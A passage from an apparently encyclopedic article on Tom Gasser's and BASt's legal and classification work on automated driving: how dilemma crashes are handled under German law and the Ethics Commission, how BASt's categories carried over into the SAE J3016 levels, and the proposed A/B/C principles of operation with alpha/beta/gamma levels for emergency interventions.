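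Gasser argued that programming an autonomous car does not amount to targeting anyone, because developers specify abstract criteria for finding the least harmful manoeuvre rather than ordering a particular manoeuvre against a particular person. He concluded that the resulting risk should have the same constitutional status as the risk from human drivers.

That answer is incomplete, because a rule to hit the older of two pedestrians would be just as abstract. Gasser excluded such rules because the constitution forbids trading one life against another. He acknowledged that existing law therefore has no solution for a car that must hit one of two people. If research showed that such cases existed and that the car's control system caused them, he wanted an open debate and probably a list of accepted criteria. His one firm position was that cars able to recognise pedestrians and cyclists should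 give particular weight to protecting them.

The Ethics Commission also rejected offsetting victims against one another, and prohibited any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition. It considered genuine choices between lives too dependent on the situation to standardise. The Technical University of Munich interviewed Christoph Lütge, a commission member, in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, under the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

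Even so, the commission thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Before an accident nobody knows who the victims will be, so a rule that lowers the risk equally for everyone is in everyone's interest. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. The comparison supplies a test of which abstract criteria are fair, which Gasser's argument lacked. But the members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them.

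Under section 1e of the 2021 Act, a driverless vehicle must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Both rules closely follow the commission's. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, reported that in August 2017 the government had adopted a plan to implement the commission's rules. Gasser's chapter has no documented link of this kind to the Act. Section 1e leaves open whether a car may steer towards one person to spare three.

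### A catalogue of requirements

Drivers may generally trust others to obey the rules, but they must also drive defensively and allow for mistakes. Courts decide case by case how to balance the two. Gasser wrote that autonomous cars must compensate for other people's obvious errors at least as well as human drivers do, but he saw that such a vague standard might be impossible to program. A manufacturer could build a car that avoids every conceivable risk, but it might hold up traffic, and other road users could take advantage of it. He therefore recommended a catalogue of uniform requirements with specific targets, much like the standards for brakes.

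Communication between drivers also had to be catalogued. Indicators and hazard lights follow fixed rules, which a computer can learn. But drivers who give up their right of way must first reach an understanding with the other driver. Many Germans do this by flashing their headlights, although the StVO does not provide for it. A machine may not detect that the situation calls for communication. Gasser thought the car's movements could help, since the StVO already requires drivers who must wait to show by the way they drive that they will do so. He expected fewer difficulties on motorways, where traffic is simpler and too fast for gestures.

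Lawmakers have since adopted the form he recommended. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste set out, section 1e lists ten capabilities that a driverless vehicle must have, a German ordinance of 2022 adds detailed approval rules, and a European regulation of the same year has its own technical annex. But section 1e adds little on the points that worried Gasser most. It requires the vehicle to obey traffic rules, including the vague duties of the StVO, and it regulates communication with the technical supervisor rather than with a cyclist at a junction. BASt researchers have proposed tests of defensive driving in an attempt to make one of those duties measurable.

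Gasser also pointed out that the law excuses drivers who break a traffic rule to avert a grave danger, provided their action is proportionate. He thought autonomous cars might need more detailed and less flexible rules. Under the 2021 Act, a vehicle that would otherwise break traffic law must put itself into a minimal risk condition and suggest possible manoeuvres to the technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve one.

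## The classification of driver assistance and automation by principle of operation

The 2012 project group defined its categories for a legal assessment, but they soon shaped an engineering standard. In January 2014 SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicles, published J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels. In their 2017 conference paper, Gasser and colleagues wrote that BASt's categories were the basis for it. SAE's committee gives the same account in the 2021 edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, writing that it reviewed the BASt report, talked to the institute and "largely adopted the BASt levels". One of the committee's principles was to start from existing work and change only what was necessary.

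### From the 2012 categories to the SAE levels

SAE mainly added a sixth level. The names below come from the 2012 report and from SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the original standard.

| BASt category, 2012 | SAE level, 2014 | Who must cope when the system reaches its limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 0, no automation | The driver, who does all the driving |
| Assisted | 1, driver assistance | The driver |
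| Partial automation | 2, partial automation | The driver |
| High automation | 3, conditional automation | The driver, when prompted |
| Full automation | 4, high automation | The system |
| No counterpart | 5, full automation | The system, wherever a human could drive |

Only "partial automation" has the same name in both schemes. SAE uses "high" and "full" one level higher than the 2012 scheme does, which makes them easy to misread. A car that drives itself on motorways and can always reach a safe stop alone is fully automated in the 2012 sense but highly automated under SAE, which reserves "full" for systems that can drive anywhere a human can. The older usage has survived in Germany. heise online's *Driving automation* pairs "partially, highly, and fully automated" with levels 2, 3 and 4, and warns that these terms are not always precise.

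The definitions also differ slightly. As defined in 2012, a highly automated system detects all its own limits. By 2021 SAE also expected the person in a level 3 car to respond to obvious vehicle failures that the system may not be monitoring, such as a broken suspension part. This expectation is closer to the duty that German law has imposed on drivers since 2017.

SAE's levels also cover cars that stop by themselves if the driver ignores the prompt to take over. These cars do not fully fit the 2012 categories. SAE calls a controlled stop in the lane a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count it when assigning a level, so a traffic jam system that stops this way remains at level 3.

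### What the levels leave out

SAE's levels describe how a driver and a system share the driving over a period of time. Automatic emergency braking takes control more forcefully than cruise control does, but only for a moment. Gasser and colleagues called it "discontinuous and intensive automation" and argued that no level of continuous automation could describe it. The same was true of collision warnings, lane departure warnings and systems that steer only to correct a drifting car. People had usually put all of these in level 1, which Gasser and colleagues rejected as inconsistent.

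SAE's 2014 definition of level 0 includes cars with warning or intervention systems, so a car that can brake to avoid a pedestrian is at the same level as one without such equipment. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, now labels level 0 "Momentary Driver Assistance", but the level still includes both warning lights and emergency braking. Gasser and his co-authors thought that functions with such an effect on road safety should be more visible.

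They developed their alternative in UR:BAN, a German research project funded by the economics ministry, with technical input from engineers in the car industry. Gasser and Rico Auerswald presented a first version at the project's final event in February 2016 and called it a draft for discussion.

### Three principles of operation

The new scheme first asks how a function acts on the driving. Gasser and colleagues call this its principle of operation and distinguish three.

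Functions under principle A inform or warn the driver and affect the car only if the driver responds. Some report a status, such as a speed limit, a brake failure or the driver's drowsiness. Others warn that the driving does not suit the situation, for example when the car leaves its lane or follows too closely. A third kind warns of a probable collision, usually shortly before an automatic intervention would begin.

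Principle B covers continuous control, for which the paper adopts SAE's levels 1 to 5, so the older categories became one branch of a larger scheme.

Under principle C, a function intervenes briefly in a situation that is likely to lead to an accident. It overrides the driver or the continuously automated system, whichever is controlling the car. Drivers can in turn override the intervention, but the authors expected that they would rarely do so in time, since the function often intervenes because drivers react too slowly.

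The paper gives Principle C its own levels, with the Greek letters alpha, beta and gamma for the extent of the intervention and Roman numerals for the type of hazard. A hazard is abstract (I) if the driver behaves unexpectedly or not at all but no collision is imminent. It is concrete (II) if only immediate action can prevent or soften a collision.

| Level | Abstract hazard (I) | Concrete hazard (II) |
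|---|---|---|
| Alpha: the function corrects or strengthens what the driver does | Steering a car back when it leaves its lane; slowing a speeding car to the limit | Adding brake pressure after the driver has braked; strengthening an evasive turn of the wheel |
| Beta: the function acts in the driver's place, with limited abilities or for a moment | An emergency assist function that steers and brakes to a stop but relies on other road users to cooperate | Automatic emergency braking; possibly automatic evasive steering in future |
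| Gamma: the function takes over completely | Driving on until the car reaches a satisfactory minimal risk condition (no product named) | Resolving the danger and managing the return of control to the driver (no product named) |

The boundaries between the cells depend largely on what happens after the intervention. At beta II, the driver has to take over immediately. At gamma II, the function also controls the handover, and if the driver does not respond, it passes smoothly into beta I or gamma I.

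### A driver who loses consciousness

A drowsiness warning comes under principle A because it gives information about the driver's status. If a driver on a motorway grows drowsy with no continuous automation switched on, the warning may persuade them to take a break, but it is useless once they lose consciousness and can no longer respond.

If the car then closes in on a slow lorry, the hazard becomes concrete. Automatic emergency braking works at level beta II, because it brakes in the driver's place. It may prevent this collision, but it also depends on the driver taking over straight afterwards. Here nobody does, so the car is again uncontrolled.

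An emergency stop function can act before any collision is imminent, so the hazard is abstract. The function is classified as beta I if it can only follow the lane and slow down, relying on other drivers to make room, and as gamma I if it can fully assess the traffic and drive to a suitable place on its own. The emergency stop system described in 2012 could be either, because the group did not specify how well it had to detect the surrounding traffic.

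For a beta I function, the paper compares a "risk-minimal" stop only with a car that nobody controls. The 2012 group had rejected that comparison as a standard for manufacturers. The two positions are compatible because the paper uses the comparison to classify functions, whereas the group was judging their quality. But a manufacturer could not defend a poor emergency stop system just because it qualifies as beta I.

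Gamma I fits the grid least well. By the paper's own account, this kind of control differs from SAE level 4 or 5 only in its objective and in the knowledge that the driver is unavailable. It can also last as long as necessary, which is hard to reconcile with a principle defined by brief intervention. The scheme is meant to classify functions by how they act, but here it classifies them by their purpose. The distinction still makes sense legally, and the 2012 group had also judged emergency stops separately.

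### The limits of the scheme, and SAE's objection

The scheme classifies single functions rather than the products that manufacturers sell. A collision protection package that first sounds an alarm and then brakes combines principles A and C, so no single label fits it. SAE levels similarly apply to whichever feature is engaged. The same car may offer cruise control at level 1, a traffic jam system at level 3 and automated valet parking at level 4.

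Gasser and his co-authors borrowed a model by the engineer Edmund Donges that divides driving into three layers: navigation (choosing a route), guidance (choosing a path and speed in traffic) and stabilisation (keeping the car on that path). Their scheme covers only guidance, so it excludes route planners and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car skids. They thought the scheme could be extended to the other layers but did not attempt it.

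Gasser and his co-authors count brief emergency interventions as automation because a machine is controlling the car at that moment, but SAE International does not. Its original standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), left out systems that intervene in an emergency and immediately disengage. The 2021 edition explains that momentary interventions neither change nor remove the driver's role, and so are not driving automation "even though they perform automated functions".

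SAE's reasoning is convincing for emergency braking, because a driver whose car can brake by itself still has to watch the road, and calling the car automated might suggest otherwise. The reasoning is less convincing for a gamma I function, which may drive for some time after the driver has stopped playing any role.

The 2017 paper and SAE International also differ on cars that do all the driving themselves. In the paper, a brief intervention may override an automated system just as it overrides a human. SAE counts crash avoidance as part of the automated system's task from level 3 upwards, because a system that left emergencies to something else would not be performing the whole driving task. Under SAE's definition, a driverless car therefore has no separate emergency braking feature. Gasser's version is more useful for examining an independent safety function as a backup.

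### From the first chapter to the 2026 handbook

The 2017 paper traces the idea to the handbook chapter by Gasser, Seeck and Bryant Walker Smith, which it dates to 2016. According to its abstract, Gasser and colleagues wanted a consistent classification of all driver assistance systems, including automation, before turning to the law. In *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, a note announcing the first edition of the American standard, Smith mentions serving on the SAE committee responsible for it.

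An SAE journal published a fuller version in February 2020. Shi and colleagues kept the three principles and the separate levels for brief interventions. They referred to the 2018 edition of J3016 and often replaced the earlier paper's "continuous" with SAE's term, "sustained".

A year later SAE cited the article in J3016 and used the three principles to show where its levels belong. This is the best evidence of the scheme's influence, but SAE included no counterpart to alpha, beta and gamma in the passage and renamed principle C "crash avoidance intervention". That name suits emergency braking better than a function that slows a speeding car on an empty road.

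The latest version, by Shi and Gasser, is in the open-access *Handbook Assisted and Automated Driving* (2026), edited by Jipp, Maurer and colleagues. The chapter's German version keeps the three principles and the restriction to guidance. Its main change seems to be one of emphasis, with separate parts on how functions under different principles interact or compete, and on how to explain the classification to users. The first categories came from legal work, and Gasser also uses the principles to organise a chapter on German law in the German handbook, where he again separates abstract from concrete hazards.

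The 2017 paper also reports that OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, had incorporated the approach into its own understanding, citing a presentation OICA gave to a United Nations working group in 2015. SAE confirms only that OICA adopted BASt's levels and added a sixth. Those levels concern only principle B. The paper also states that a Euro NCAP working group on information, warning and intervention had accepted the structure and was using it to categorise its requirements. This is plausible given the group's subject, but it is the paper's own account.

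### Three modes for users, and doubts about levels

BASt proposed three modes for communicating with the public, because most drivers need to know whether they have to watch the road, not the six levels or the grid of Greek letters. In assisted mode (levels 1 and 2), the driver has to keep watching. In automated mode (level 3), the driver may turn to something else but has to take over when prompted. In autonomous mode (levels 4 and 5), the system drives and needs no human fallback. According to Aussiedlerbote's *The five stages of autonomous driving*, BASt wanted only specialists to keep using the older terms.

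The proposal came from the institute rather than from Gasser personally. His co-author Andre Seeck had publicly called for clearer terms in an interview with Markus Schöttle, *Defining assisted, automated and autonomous driving more clearly!* (2019). The title's wording is somewhat unfortunate, because SAE advises against the term "autonomous". The modes also exclude emergency braking, since they only group the levels of continuous automation. They address the driver's most urgent question but do not provide the visibility that Gasser and his co-authors had wanted.

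Euro NCAP uses three very similar modes. In *Euro NCAP's First Step to Assess Automated Driving Systems*, Schram explains that a level does not indicate where and when a system can be used, which may differ between manufacturers. Euro NCAP therefore combines each mode with defined operating conditions. Schram concedes that the difference between its automated and autonomous modes is "subtle".

Another criticism is that people read too much into the level numbers. SAE itself states that the levels are names rather than a ranking of quality, and that they reflect the manufacturer's design intent, not measured performance. A level 3 system limited to slow motorway traffic may handle far fewer situations than a good level 2 system, but only the level 3 system allows the driver to look away. heise online expects this difference to become a growing problem as level 2 systems improve, because their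 drivers remain responsible however well the car steers.

American researchers had judged SAE's levels more favourably early on. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* of the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership compared the schemes of BASt, SAE and NHTSA and found that SAE's best met its five criteria for defining levels. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the J3016 committee compared the standard to a constitution, which should settle the fundamentals and leave the details to more specialised groups. Criticism has continued. Elisabeth Shi co-wrote *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026), a journal article on the standard's development and its critics, with Kim, Novakazi and colleagues. By October 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text as *Taxonomy and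 definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), had marked that text for revision.
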